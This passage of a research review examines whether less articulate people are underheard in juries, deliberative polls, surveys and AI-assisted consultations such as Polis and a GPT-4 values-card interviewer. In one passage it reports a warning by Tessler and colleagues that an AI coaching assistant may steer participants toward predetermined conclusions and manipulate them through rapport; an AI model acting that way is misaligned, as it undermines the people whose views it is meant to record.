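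White members spoke 141 more words than people of colour. The researchers grouped everyone who was not white together because 86 per cent of the participants were white. White members also spoke earlier, had their last turn closer to the end, and mentioned their own preference more often. The gap in voice remained after the researchers controlled for differences in what people wanted, and results were similar when they controlled for education, sex, age and income. The gap did not shrink noticeably when a jury had a second person of colour, and too few juries had three or more to tell whether it would shrink then.

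Elder and her colleagues counted how often the rest of the jury mentioned the figure each member had privately written down as their preference, whether to support it or to attack it. On average they found no racial difference. But when people of colour wanted a figure far from the jury's median, the others mentioned it less, while white members' figures got about the same attention however unusual they were.

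Part of that may result from silence, since people are less likely to discuss a figure that nobody has proposed. The researchers acknowledge this but say they couldn't remove this effect statistically without distorting the comparison by race.

These preferences are also much easier to express than reasons. Anyone who can say "half a million dollars" can state one, so a lack of articulacy can hardly explain why some people didn't. Reticence is a better explanation, and people may have held back because they expected a poor reception. The two groups did choose somewhat different words. White members more often used legal terms from the case materials, such as "reckless disregard", while people of colour used more words about harm and fairness, such as "suffer" and "wrong". Elder and her colleagues did not score the quality of anyone's reasons or test whether the legal vocabulary persuaded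 people, but this sort of difference in wording would matter if a judge or an official read the transcripts.

The effect on the result is harder to establish. About 60 per cent of juries settled on the preference they had mentioned most, and 80 per cent came within one point of it on the rating scale. Mentioning a preference often might have led juries to choose it, or they might have talked most about the preference that most members already held. An earlier study that Elder and colleagues cite did find that white members had more influence over group decisions.

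Two other experiments they mention show that race can have varied effects. In one, people thought a Black actor more emotional than a white actor who expressed the same angry message, so wording cannot explain the difference. In the other, Sommers (2006) compared all-white juries with juries of four white and two Black members. The mixed juries deliberated more carefully, and their white members were more likely to believe the defendant was innocent. Sommers did not measure how much the Black jurors said, so their effect may have come from their arguments or simply from their presence.

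### When talking more does not persuade

The strongest evidence against the critics comes from Deliberative Polls, in which a roughly random sample of the public answers a questionnaire, reads briefing material, discusses the issue in small groups, questions experts, and answers the questionnaire again. Siu analysed five of these polls, held in the United States between 2002 and 2005, with 1,474 participants in 99 small groups. One took place face to face and four online, by voice only. Siu isn't a neutral party, since her centre runs such polls, but it makes the data available to other researchers.

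Siu found no significant difference between men and women in speaking time, number of words or number of statements. People with higher incomes took more time and used more words but spoke less often. In discussions of presidential primary candidates, white participants made more statements than others but did not use more time or words. In discussions of health care and education, people of colour made more statements and used more time and words than white participants, speaking for an average of 20 minutes each compared with 13. Age made a difference only on health care and education, where people over fifty made more statements and took more time.

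These results are much more even than those from Phoenix, but they rest on less evidence than the headline number suggests. The transcripts of three polls did not identify speakers, so Siu could make these comparisons for only two, and she had income data for only one of those. She also doesn't report talking time by education, which would have been the most useful comparison for studying articulacy.

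Siu measured the quality of reasons by counting how many accompanied each statement in all five sets of transcripts. "I support free trade" has none, while "I oppose free trade because it takes jobs from the United States" has one. Groups whose members knew more about the issue beforehand made more reasoned statements, but groups with more highly educated members or more white members offered fewer reasons. Younger groups made more statements with two or more reasons. The balance of men and women, income and party made no difference.

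Siu suggests that people with a high social position may feel less need to justify themselves. This is plausible and fits Levine's point that not having to explain oneself is a privilege. But Siu compared groups, not individuals. If a group with many graduates gave few reasons, the graduates may have offered few themselves, or the others may have said less in their company. The count also doesn't measure whether a reason is good or whether a listener could follow it. Joan would score well on the homework question, and Derek would score nothing.

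To examine influence, Siu first checked whether groups ended up closer to the opinions advantaged participants had held at the start. If advantage had no effect, this should happen about half the time.

| Advantaged participants | Average share of groups that moved towards their opinion | Range across the five polls |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 0.515 | 0.438 to 0.558 |
| People with a degree | 0.542 | 0.448 to 0.714 |
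| People with an income of $60,000 or more | 0.526 | 0.479 to 0.617 |
| White participants | 0.484 | 0.438 to 0.563 |

The averages are all close to 50 per cent. Education has the highest average and by far the widest range, and in one poll about 71 per cent of groups moved towards the graduates' view. With five polls on different subjects, this could be chance, or graduates may have had an advantage on that subject. The measure is also crude. It records the direction of a movement but not its size, and a group may move towards the graduates' view after reading the briefing, without being persuaded by a graduate.

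She then asked whether people moved towards those who talked most. In symbols, the model was roughly

*Δᵢ = α + βG₋ᵢ + γOᵢ + δKᵢ*

where *Δᵢ* is the change in person *i*'s opinion, *Oᵢ* is that person's opinion before the discussion and *Kᵢ* is their knowledge. *G₋ᵢ* is the average prior opinion of everyone else in the group, with talkative members weighted more heavily. Take two people who start with the same opinion and know the same amount, but whose groups' talkers lean in opposite directions. If talking a lot persuades people, the two should drift apart, and *β* should be positive.

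None of the five coefficients that Siu reports was statistically significant, and only two had the predicted sign. She concludes that those who talked more did not influence the outcome more. However, she got similar results when she weighted every member's opinion equally. This suggests that people moved little towards the views of the rest of their group, talkative or not. If so, members had little influence on each other, and the briefing or the experts may have caused most of the change in opinion. The result is reassuring about Deliberative Polls, but it is weaker evidence on whether fluent people persuade others when discussion is the main thing that changes minds.

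### Does the setting explain the difference?

Siu attributes the equality in her polls to their design. People arrive with balanced information, they spend part of the time preparing questions for the experts instead of arguing with each other, and trained moderators invite everyone to speak and keep the tone polite. She thinks the moderators may matter most. The comparison with the Phoenix juries makes her explanation believable, but the juries also differed from her polls in many other ways.

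| | Phoenix mock juries | Siu's Deliberative Polls |
|---|---|---|
| Who led the discussion | A foreperson chosen by the group | A trained moderator |
| Information | One legal case, on video and in writing | Briefing approved by both sides, and experts to question |
| Time | Up to 30 minutes for the first decision | Five to six hours for each online poll |
| Medium | In person | Voice only in four polls, in person in one |
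| How it ended | A unanimous group decision | A questionnaire for each participant |

Choosing a foreperson may widen the racial gap in how early jurors speak. White jurors in Phoenix were more than twice as likely as others to get the role, and the gap shrank when Elder and colleagues accounted for who was foreperson. A group with a hired moderator doesn't have to give one participant that role.

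How the discussion ends probably matters too. A juror who can't answer a confident opponent has to give in or hold up everyone else, whereas a poll participant can still answer the poll however they like. So fluent people might win many verdicts while changing few minds, in which case the jury researchers and Siu could both be right. Researchers could test this by asking jurors privately, after the verdict, what they think. The Phoenix participants answered such a question, but on a different scale from the one they had used before the discussion, so the two answers are hard to compare.

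This explanation is still only a reasonable guess. Siu's five polls all had the same basic design, so they can't show which part of it produced the result. Fishkin and Mansbridge themselves wrote in 2017 that nobody had systematically studied the role of inequality under different designs, and they called for controlled experiments. The setting also can't explain everything, because a unanimity rule, which sounds as if it treats everyone equally, removed the gap for outnumbered women in one set of groups but left a racial gap in another.

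Ordinary public meetings also differ from both of these studies because their participants are self-selected. Einstein, Glick and Palmer, whom Elder and her colleagues cite, found that white people made up 80 per cent of adults in the Massachusetts places they studied but 95 per cent of those who spoke at planning and zoning meetings. Random recruitment helps reduce this problem before the discussion starts, but a moderator can't because they only see the people who came.

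### What a convenor can change

A moderator is the usual remedy, but there is some recent evidence on discussions without one. *Keeping the human in the (Waves) loop* (2026), by a staff member at the British think tank Demos, describes an online trial in the London borough of Camden. More than 1,200 residents first said what would matter most to them if they or a loved one needed care. Then 41 residents, chosen at random to reflect the borough, discussed adult social care over three sessions. A trained facilitator led some of the discussions. Participants largely ran the others themselves, with software prompting anyone who hadn't spoken.

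The groups without a facilitator started badly, some of them in silence, but improved with practice. Between 83 and 93 per cent of participants, depending on the session, agreed that they had opportunities to share their views. If everyone answered, the lower figure means that about seven of the 41 people did not agree. One participant noticed two others who hardly spoke and seemed nervous, though they also seemed to have things to say. Several people found even 10 to 15 minutes without a facilitator too long.

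Demos left the question open, which seems right, because the trial didn't use transcripts to count who spoke, and people given an opportunity to speak may not use it. The trial does suggest that a nudge is a weak substitute for a person who can ask a quiet member an easy question. But facilitators cost more, since each can run only one small group at a time, while software can run any number at once.

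Turn-taking rules are cheaper. In Siu's online polls, participants joined a visible queue to speak, and moderators could mute a speaker or move people up and down the queue. Talking times were fairly even, which is encouraging, but a moderator was always present, so the effect of the queue alone is unknown. Timed turns can equalise talking time almost by definition, but they don't help someone who spends two minutes failing to find the words. Where talking time has little effect on opinions, as in Siu's analysis, equalising it should also have little effect. Timed turns seem more worthwhile in a group like the Phoenix juries, which has to settle on one of the options its members have mentioned.

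Delaying the first vote requires no extra resources. Gastil and colleagues distinguish juries that vote early and then argue about verdicts from juries that work through the evidence before voting. They suggest that the slower approach may give people in the minority more equal time and respect, but they did not measure this.

Unanimity has the best experimental support of these remedies, but only for women who are outnumbered. Majority rule removed the gap where women were numerous, so a convenor needs to know who will attend before choosing a rule. Elder and colleagues found a gap for people of colour even under unanimity, but they had no majority-rule groups for comparison, so unanimity may still have narrowed it.

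Audio-only rooms hide some of what listeners react to, such as a Rolex, but listeners still hear a speaker's accent and wording. Demos tried these rooms for part of the conversation in Camden and found that they did not seem to be the key to getting people to speak. Several participants said they would have preferred to see each other, and the staff thought that starting with video on was crucial for building relationships. Siu found no consistent domination by the privileged in her voice-only polls, but she gives no separate results for the poll held face to face.

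### Giving a dissenter a language model

The Habermas Machine drafts a joint statement for the whole group, but a language model could also join the discussion on the side of whoever is outnumbered. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, tried two ways of doing this with 96 people in South Korea. Each of the 24 online groups had three "seniors" and one "junior", with roles assigned at random, and had to choose someone to promote or a contractor to hire. Instructions steered the seniors towards the safe option and the junior towards the bold one, and the seniors would decide afterwards whether the junior deserved a bonus.

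Every group held one discussion without AI and one with it. In half the groups, a model posted its own polite counterarguments every eight turns. In the other half, the junior member could also send the model private messages, which it paraphrased and posted as its own. Only the junior member knew about this channel, which was meant to let them dissent anonymously.

The counterarguments made juniors more satisfied with the decision and with the process. With the private channel, juniors felt less safe speaking up (an average of 3.17 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.25 without AI) and rated their own influence lower. They typed somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Each version had only 12 juniors, all role-playing, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain.

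The interviews suggest why the channel failed. Juniors had hoped their opinions would carry more weight coming from the AI, but saw the seniors pass over them. One senior said, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it." Using the AI hid the junior's low rank, but the AI had low rank too. Some juniors also struggled to follow the discussion while deciding what to tell the AI and waiting for its next turn.

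Neither version gave juniors much more influence. Across the experiment, the groups chose what the seniors preferred about 80 per cent of the time, and Lee and colleagues report that the counterarguments left final decisions largely unchanged, although juniors felt better about them. This is a reason to be careful about treating the Seattle jurors' satisfaction as evidence of influence, since people can come to like a process more without gaining any power in it.

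Lee and colleagues assigned the roles at random, and most participants had a degree, so the experiment did not test whether better wording helps people who struggle to express a view. But one junior's complaint about the paraphrase is relevant to people who do need that help: "It conveyed my idea too formally... I would have said it differently."

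## Composing an answer or choosing one when people are asked alone

When people answer a consultation alone, no foreperson talks over them and no seniors ignore them, so it matters more whether they are asked to compose an answer or choose one. Choosing spares them from having to find the words, but limits them to what somebody else thought of.

### Who leaves the box empty

People skip open questions, which they must answer in writing, much more often than questions with boxes to tick. How often they do so probably depends on how hard the question is. For Pew Research Center's *Why do some open-ended survey questions result in higher item nonresponse rates*, researchers sorted a set of the centre's open questions by the answer they called for: several sentences in 48 per cent of cases, a phrase in 35 per cent and a single word in 17 per cent. They used the estimated time needed to answer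 as a measure of difficulty, because earlier research had found that people skip demanding questions more often. They also noted that beginning a question with "In a sentence or two…" signals that one word isn't enough. Such a hint is easy to add and might encourage people to write more.

Short or thin answers are harder to study than blank ones because someone has to judge their quality. Xu et al., in *Measuring the Response Quality of Open-Ended Questions*, cite studies that link the quality of open answers to the respondent's age, education and interest in the subject, and to the device they answer on. The link with education is what one would expect if articulacy matters, but a short answer may also reflect a lack of interest or the use of a phone.

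Some scholars doubted open questions because they thought the answers partly measured how well people can articulate a response. In *What Do Open-Ended Questions Measure?*, the political scientist John Geer (1988) examined whether people who don't answer such questions are unable to or uninterested. Almost everyone answered the open questions he studied, which came from the Center for Political Studies, an American survey organisation. The few who didn't seemed uninterested in the particular question, and he saw no sign that they were unable to answer open questions in general. He thought they would probably respond if they had a reason to.

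This is good evidence against the idea that a large part of the public leaves the box empty because they can't put their views into words, but much weaker evidence that those who answer express their views fully. Derek would count among Geer's respondents, although he left most of what he thinks off the form. Surveys of that period also usually had an interviewer, and it is harder to say nothing to a person than to skip a box on a screen.

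Researchers can also mistake lack of ability for lack of interest, because someone who expects to write a bad answer has good reason to find the question uninteresting and will say so.

Asking people to compose an answer loses people like Derek, but it also catches things that ready-made answers miss. An experiment in *Do Open-Ended Questions Measure "Salient" Issues?* (Geer, 1991) found that open comments do, on balance, reflect the concerns that matter to people. *Ambivalence About International Trade in Open- and Closed-ended Survey Responses* (Chang, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) compared closed questions about trade with what Americans wrote or said in 2016 when asked for their likes and dislikes. The open answers were considerably more complex and ambivalent, and in many cases more negative, than studies using only closed questions had suggested. Closed questions have no option for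 a person who thinks that trade makes shirts cheap but also closed her father's factory.

### Bourdieu on the people with no reply

In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, the French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu (1973) attacked three assumptions behind opinion polls: that everyone can produce an opinion, that all opinions are worth the same, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. His evidence against the first assumption came from the "no replies", which newspapers tended to leave out.

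He gave an invented example. Asked whether they favour the government, 20 per cent of people say yes, 50 per cent say no and 30 per cent don't reply. If the pollster drops the 30 per cent, a government that half the public opposes becomes one that 71 per cent oppose. That would be harmless if the silent people were a random slice of the public, but Bourdieu found that they weren't:

- Women gave no reply more often than men, and the difference grew as questions became more political.
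- Less educated people gave no reply more often than educated people, and that difference grew as questions called for more knowledge.
- On ethical questions, such as whether children should be punished, social classes differed only slightly.
- People also fell silent when a question was awkward for them in particular, as the situation in Czechoslovakia was for French people who voted Communist.

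The Communist voters were presumably reticent, like the opponents of school integration whom Berinsky studied. Bourdieu explained the rest by what he called political competence. To answer a political question as the pollster intends, a person must first see it as political and then have political categories to apply to it. He compared the chance of having an opinion on such questions to the chance of visiting a museum, since both rise with schooling. In his research, a student in a far-left movement could distinguish 45 positions to the left of a small socialist party, while a middle-level executive saw none.

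Knowledge is probably only part of the explanation. People also need to feel entitled to an opinion, which would help explain why women were quieter on exactly the questions that French society treated as men's business. A woman who says "I leave that to my husband" may know as much as he does. Better wording would not help her, because she has already decided that the question is not hers to answer.

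All this happened in polls that mostly asked people to pick an answer, so offering ready-made answers doesn't get everyone to respond. Class made only a slight difference on ethical questions, which is more encouraging because consultations on AI behaviour often ask them. The homework question is an example, and Bourdieu's pattern suggests that Derek would at least have answered it.

Bourdieu argued that people lower in the social hierarchy tend to treat the punishment of children, or relations between teachers and students, as moral matters, while the upper classes can treat them as political. Sociologists had concluded from answers to such questions that working-class people were authoritarian. Bourdieu replied that this was true for questions about parents and children or about the sexes, but that on questions about strikes and employers' power, the better-off were the ones who resisted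 change. The organisers of a consultation that asked only about family life could therefore record everyone's answers correctly and still draw the wrong conclusion about what a whole class of people wants.

### Kohlberg's interview and what it rewards

The closest precedent for the debate about consultations is a decades-long argument among moral psychologists over whether to ask people for reasons or let them choose from a list. Lawrence Kohlberg, an American psychologist, believed that moral thinking develops through six stages. Roughly, people at the lower stages appeal to personal gain or affection, those in the middle appeal to law and social order, and those at the top, whom he called postconventional, appeal to principles for judging the law itself.

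In Kohlberg's Moral Judgment Interview, a person hears a dilemma, says what ought to happen and explains why. In the best-known dilemma, a man named Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug for his sick wife. The scorer tries to set aside the content of the explanation, such as mentions of law or marriage, and classify the form of reasoning. Kohlberg spent the last decade of his life on a scoring system that did this in four layers, and he once described the scoring as "relatively error-free".

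James Rest, who developed a rival test, thought this was far too optimistic. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, object that an interview presumes people know how they reached a judgment and can explain it. They cite experiments in which people preferred shapes they had seen too briefly to notice but could not say why, and studies of experts who could solve a problem but not describe how. They also observe that Kohlberg's interviewees tended to sound like the philosopher John Rawls, whose theory he used, while those of his critic Carol Gilligan sounded like feminists. This should worry anyone who plans to interview the public about values.

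People who score transcripts can also mistake dialect for poor reasoning, as the linguist William Labov warned that listeners do. Suppose one man says that Heinz "ain't got no choice, that's his wife", and another says that the duties of marriage outweigh the right to property. The scorer is supposed to look past the wording, but has to infer the parts of the first man's argument because only the second man has named his.

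Scorers of Kohlberg's interview hardly ever found postconventional thinking, in the United States or anywhere else, a point for which Rest and colleagues cite John Snarey's 1985 cross-cultural review. This was embarrassing for a theory that defined the whole sequence of stages from the highest ones. Narvaez and Bock (2002), in *Moral Schemas and Tacit Judgement*, attribute the rarity to the demands of the interview. To score well, people have to set out their reasoning logically and coherently, which training in moral philosophy makes easier but everyday life may not. They compare people who cannot do this to a world-class athlete who fails as a coach because she has never had to put what she does into words.

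### Rest's questionnaire

The Defining Issues Test, which Rest developed in the 1970s, removes the explaining. People read six short stories, including the one about Heinz, and for each of them they:

1. say whether the person should act, should not act, or that they can't decide;
2. rate 12 considerations for how important they are;
3. rank the four most important.

The considerations are short questions, such as whether a community's laws are going to be upheld, or whether it isn't natural for a loving husband to care so much for his wife that he would steal. Rest and his colleagues deliberately kept them fragmentary so that people would fill in the meaning from their own way of thinking. A person's score depends on how far they rank the postconventional considerations at the top and rate them above the others.

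Many people preferred a postconventional argument when they saw one, even though they could never have produced it themselves. Rest and colleagues compare this to a telephone number from ten years ago, which is hard to recall but easier to pick from a list of five. We would expect this result if people had scored lower in Kohlberg's interview because they were less articulate.

Choosing an answer doesn't prove that someone remembers it or thinks that way, though. Someone who has forgotten the number will still guess the right one a fifth of the time, and someone with no postconventional thoughts may pick a consideration because it sounds wise. Kohlberg considered the method "quick and dirty" and teased its users about alchemy. The two tests give different estimates of how many people think postconventionally, and that difference alone doesn't show which is right.

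### Does choosing still reward verbal ability?

The gap between more and less educated people on Rest's test is very large, though one might expect it to be small if articulacy had been the main obstacle. Rest and colleagues report that in samples running from junior high school students to people with doctorates, education accounts for 30 to 50 per cent of the variation in scores, while sex accounts for less than half of one per cent.

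Graduates may score higher partly because they really do hold different views. In a dozen studies with 755 students in all, scores rose considerably between the first and last years of college, and a ten-year study also found gains among people who had not gone to college. The scale is also designed to rate some views above others. A person who holds that an act is wrong because God forbids it, and that nobody may question this, is not postconventional on the developers' definition, however well she puts it. Scores also correlate fairly strongly with political attitudes, typically between 0.40 and 0.65.

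Alternatively, the test may partly measure verbal ability. Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct From Verbal Ability?*, examined this with adolescents in the top half of one per cent for intellectual ability. (This is Cheryl Sanders, not the Lynn Sanders who wrote "Against Deliberation".) In two studies, these adolescents scored higher than both peers of average ability and college freshmen four or five years older. Their advantage seemed to come from their verbal ability and not from any other psychological variable in the studies. Sanders and colleagues could not confirm that the test measures something distinct from verbal ability, and they advised researchers to measure verbal ability as well when studying moral reasoning.

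Thoma, Narvaez, Rest and Derryberry replied in 1999 with an article on whether moral judgment reduces to political attitude or verbal ability. According to a summary by Rest and colleagues, the four reviewed more than 20 studies and found that scores on the test predict other things, such as responses to moral education and choices on public issues, beyond what verbal ability or general intelligence predicts. They had helped to build the test, which is a reason for some caution about their findings.

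Both sides can be largely right because they asked different questions. A score can contain useful information that a vocabulary test misses and still be higher for people with large vocabularies. Neither result shows directly whether two people with the same moral view but different verbal ability would get the same score, which is what an organiser worried about articulacy bias needs to know. The adolescents were also extreme cases, so the size of their advantage is weak evidence about ordinary members of the public.

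Verbal ability can still affect the ratings. The test requires the reading level of a 12-year-old. Rest and colleagues explain that people give low ratings both to considerations that strike them as simplistic and to those that make no sense to them. So the same low rating can come from someone who understood a consideration and thought it didn't matter, or from someone who didn't understand it. Even "can't decide" is ambiguous. According to the Center for the Study of Ethical Development's *About the DIT*, researchers think this response depends partly on how easily a person processes moral information.

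Asking the same thing in two ways might help an organiser spot people who are confused. In Rest's test, researchers can compare a person's ratings with their rankings, and someone who ranks a principle first but rates similar principles low may not have followed the task. But Rest and colleagues interpret such inconsistency mainly as a sign that a person is moving between ways of thinking. An organiser who discarded inconsistent answers would therefore lose people who were simply undecided.

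### Voting on other people's statements

Polis is software for running a choosing task with many people. Participants see one short statement at a time and vote to agree, disagree or pass. They can also add statements for others to vote on, and the software groups people who vote alike. The Collective Intelligence Project and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, used Polis in 2023 for Collective Constitutional AI, a consultation with Americans on the rules a chatbot should follow. This is where Klingefjord and colleagues found "The AI should be fun".

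This helps Derek a lot, because one articulate person can supply the words for everyone who shares her view. If Joan writes "Find out why a child is struggling before suggesting punishment", he can agree with it in two seconds, and his vote counts as much as hers.

The trouble is that somebody has to be Joan. Suppose that *n* participants hold a certain view, and that each of them independently has a probability *p* of writing a statement that the others would recognise as theirs. The probability that at least one such statement appears is

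*P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ*

In an invented example, each member of one group has a 10 per cent chance of writing a usable statement, and each member of another has a 2 per cent chance.

| People who hold the view | Chance it appears if *p* = 0.10 | Chance it appears if *p* = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 41% | 10% |
| 40 | 99% | 55% |
| 200 | Almost 100% | 98% |

Articulacy hardly matters for a view that 200 people hold, but if only 40 people hold it, the less articulate group has little better than an even chance of finding anything to vote for. In general, that group needs about five times as many members as the more articulate group to have the same chance. The real chances are likely to be worse for some groups, because people who share a background often share reasons for not writing, so whether one member writes isn't independent of whether the others do.

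A comparison between individuals would miss this. Joan and Derek hold the same view and see the same statements, so by the definition in symbols there is no bias between them. Whole groups lose out when they include many people like Derek but nobody like Joan. To detect this, an organiser would have to compare the pool of statements with views collected another way, for instance by talking to people who voted but wrote nothing.

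Bourdieu had noticed much the same problem with questionnaires. He complained that pollsters leave out possible answers, or offer one answer several times in different words, which gives it more chances of being chosen. Without a preliminary survey, he said, they can't know whether they have foreseen the full range of answers. He also looked at who decides what to ask. French polling institutes had asked fewer than 20 questions about education between 1960 and 1963, but more than 200 after the student revolt of May 1968, most of them about what worried the government. They often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools, and very rarely whether teachers should teach differently.

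Organisers of a Polis consultation usually write some opening statements themselves, so they face the same temptation. A preliminary round would help. They could pay a few dozen people from groups that seldom write to talk through the issue, turn what they said into statements, and check the wording with them before anyone votes. Organisers tend to just post a link, presumably because it takes less work.

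Short statements also make it even harder to tell from a vote what the voter cares about. Rest's colleagues wanted people to read their own meaning into a fragment, but this is unhelpful in a consultation. Two people may agree that "the AI should respect parents", one because she thinks children should obey and the other because he thinks parents know their children best, yet want different answers to the homework question.

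### Pairs and cards

Organisers can also show people two statements and ask which one they prefer. This suits people who find it hard to say how strongly they agree with something but can tell which of two things they like better. A common way to turn the choices into a ranking gives each statement *i* a strength *sᵢ* and assumes that

*P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)*

so that a statement with a strength of 3 should beat one with a strength of 1 in three comparisons out of four. The organisers then look for the strengths that best fit all the choices people made. Twenty statements make 190 pairs and a hundred make 4,950, so each participant sees only a few.

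Asking people to choose between two statements also has drawbacks. They have to read two statements instead of one for each choice, which is hard on slow readers. Unless the organisers let people decline to choose, someone who dislikes both statements has to pick one, and the result will show support for something she rejects. And because the ranking is relative, a statement can come first even when every statement in the pool is bad.

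In card sorting, the participant sorts cards, each with one short statement on it, into piles such as "matters to me", "doesn't matter" and "not sure". Some organisers let people invent their own piles. The cards stay on the table, so nobody has to remember the earlier ones, and people can change their minds by moving a card. A helper can read the cards aloud to someone who reads badly or not at all. If there are blank cards, a participant who finds nothing that fits can dictate a new one, which makes card sorting partly a composing task, but only for people who want that.

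A helper at the table can also steer people without meaning to, by reading one card more warmly than the next. Providing a helper takes about as much staff time as an interview. That seems worthwhile for a few dozen people with reading difficulties, but few organisers could do it for a thousand.

### Simpler text, other languages and pictures

Organisers can also make a task less verbally demanding without changing its type. The best-documented recent attempt is iDEM, the European Union project that produced the rewritten sentence about life expectancy in Sharoff's example. A small language model predicts what kinds of change each sentence needs, such as explaining a term, replacing a word, spelling out an abbreviation, compressing the text or leaving something out. A larger model then uses these predictions to rewrite the sentence. The project covers Catalan, Italian, Spanish and English.

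Splitting the work in this way lets a person check what the software set out to change. The rewritten sentence about how long babies were expected to live is much easier to read than the original, but it makes life expectancy sound like a forecast for those babies. Statisticians usually calculate life expectancy from the death rates of the time, and the babies may well live longer. The slip does no harm here, but one of that size in a statement people are about to vote on could change what they think they are agreeing to.

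The project's 2025 test on parliamentary and United Nations documents showed that simpler text is needed, but a consultation would also have to find out whether people who get the simpler version understand more, answer more often or answer differently. The most useful trial would randomly give participants either the original or the simplified statements and test whether simplifying narrows the gap in passes and skipped questions between more and less educated people.

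Simplified statements help most in a choosing task, where most of the work is reading. In a composing task, Derek would understand the question better but still have to write an answer. Letting people answer in their own language helps with the writing as well. Sharoff notes that languages differ in the choices they force on a speaker, such as *tu* or *vous* in French and the many politeness markers in Japanese. A person writing to officials in a second language can get these wrong and seem rude or childish. She gets them right without thinking in her own language, although a translator then decides how she will sound to her readers.

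People who have trouble with both reading and writing can answer with pictures. The participant places each photograph or drawing under a happy, neutral or unhappy face, and a helper notes or photographs the result. Suppose Derek had three drawings for the homework question, of a parent talking with the boy, a parent switching off the computer, and the two of them writing out a rule. If he could lay them in order, he would put the conversation on the left and the rule on the right. He would express more this way than with "Ask what's up with him first", since the order includes Joan's point that rules come afterwards, and he would not have had to write anything.

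But whoever draws the pictures has the same power as the person who writes the statements. People can't point to a boy who is unhappy at school unless someone has drawn him. Pictures also show actions better than reasons, and "a child who feels heard will often keep the rules" would be very hard to draw. Derek's row of drawings would show what he wants the parent to do, and in what order, but the organisers would still have to ask him why.

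## Letting a language model ask the follow-up questions

A human interviewer could ask Derek why he would talk to the boy first, and keep asking until his answer was clear. Few organisers can pay for a thousand such interviews, but a language model can ask follow-up questions cheaply. It can ask Derek which of several meanings he had in mind, try an easier question if he gets stuck, and do the same for every other participant.

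When a language model asks follow-up questions, people don't need to be as articulate. On a blank form, Derek has to guess how much the organisers want, think of his reasons without a prompt, put them in order and write them down. In an interview he only has to answer the next question, and a fragment is often enough.

A model could also prepare people to speak for themselves. In *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) suggest that it could talk with each participant before a group meets and ask clarifying questions, which might offset differences in verbal ability. They call this "deliberative upskilling", a term they credit to a 2025 paper by Summerfield and colleagues. The idea is still a proposal. It might change how Derek sounds, as a course in public speaking might, but it would be much quicker. Tessler and colleagues also warn that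 an assistant may steer people towards predetermined conclusions, and that one-to-one coaching builds rapport, which adds a risk of manipulation.

Whether any of this narrows the gap depends on who gains more from it. If *g* is the improvement in the fidelity of a person's record, then

*new gap = old gap − (g for Derek − g for Joan)*

and the gap shrinks only if Derek gains more than Joan. There is a good reason to expect that he would, since a follow-up has much more left to find behind his six words than behind her paragraph. On the other hand, Joan is probably better at using a coach, because she can tell it what she wants help with.

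### The moral graph interview

Klingefjord and colleagues built a chatbot interviewer of this kind on OpenAI's GPT-4. Participants picked one of three questions that someone might ask a chatbot: the one about homework, one from a Christian girl considering an abortion, or one about the weapons that rioters used at the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The interviewer then asked what ChatGPT should consider in its reply.

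The aim was to produce a values card, a short structured statement of what a person attends to in a choice. One card for the homework question has the title "Igniting Curiosity" and lists things to look out for, such as signs of genuine curiosity and moments when someone's eyes light up with interest. Hardly anyone talks like this unprompted, so the designers gave the chatbot four ways to get there:

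- **Similar choices.** It usually began by asking what the person pays attention to when choosing by the value they are trying to express.
- **The good behind a rule.** If the person replied with a rule or a slogan, it could ask what good thing the rule is there to make possible.
- **Personal history.** If the person couldn't answer, it could ask about a time when they had lived by this value, and what they paid attention to then.
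- **Role models.** If no story came to mind, it could ask about somebody they admire for living by the value, and what that person would pay attention to.

"Ask what's up with him first" is a rule, so the chatbot would probably ask Derek what the rule is for. If he didn't know what to say, it could ask for a story, and he might remember a nephew who stopped doing his homework because he couldn't see the board. The model, not Derek, would draw the principle from the story. If he couldn't think of a story, he could describe someone he knew who was good with children, such as an uncle. Each fallback requires less abstraction than the question before it, which is what someone with Derek's difficulty needs.

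All four questions still require people to know what they pay attention to, and they may not, an objection Rest and colleagues made to Kohlberg's interview. Telling a personal story also means revealing something private, and a man who would happily tell a neighbour about his son may not want to tell a chatbot.

The chatbot was instructed to check, before writing the card, that the person's criteria were not merely instrumental, meaning useful only for getting something else. Klingefjord and colleagues give the example of choosing a restaurant for a meal with a dear friend. You need one that is open, but you value one that allows for a close conversation, and only the second criterion belongs on a card. They admit that the distinction is a bit vague. It may also disadvantage people who give practical reasons for things they care about deeply. If Derek says that asking first "just works better",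 he may mean that it saves time or that a boy deserves a hearing. If he means the second, a chatbot that takes him literally will leave that reason off the card.

A further prompt turned the remaining criteria into a card, and the participant could ask for changes until satisfied.

### Getting someone else's card

Many participants would have ended up with a card that the model first wrote for another person. The software kept a pool of cards, which was empty at the start. When it made a new card, it didn't show it to the participant straight away but looked for cards in the pool with a similar meaning, and a prompt asked the model whether any of them expressed the same value. To count as the same, two cards had to meet four conditions:

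1. People following either card would pay attention to exactly the same things.
2. A person who had produced one card would feel that the other fully captured what they cared about.
3. The cards were about equally detailed.
4. The people behind both cards would accept any remaining difference as an oversight to correct.

If the model found a match, the participant saw the existing card and said how well it represented them. Otherwise the new card went into the pool.

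The finished graph had 85 values. If 485 of the 500 participants reached a card, and those 85 values were the whole pool, then about 400 of the 485, more than four in five, had a card that first came from someone else.

This could help Derek a great deal. His card would have the same wording as Joan's, so no reader could tell which of them had struggled. Voting on other people's statements has a similar advantage, but here Derek doesn't have to wait for the right statement to appear on his screen.

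The conditions for merging are strict, but a model applies them by comparing only the cards. If the interview got little out of Derek, his card will be vague, and a vague card is easier to match with the wrong one. He can't compare the two because he hasn't seen his own. The order in which cards arrive also matters. If Derek's card entered the pool first and the model matched Joan's to it, she could lose her point about rules coming afterwards, which would make their records more equal by making hers worse.

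### What the averages can hide

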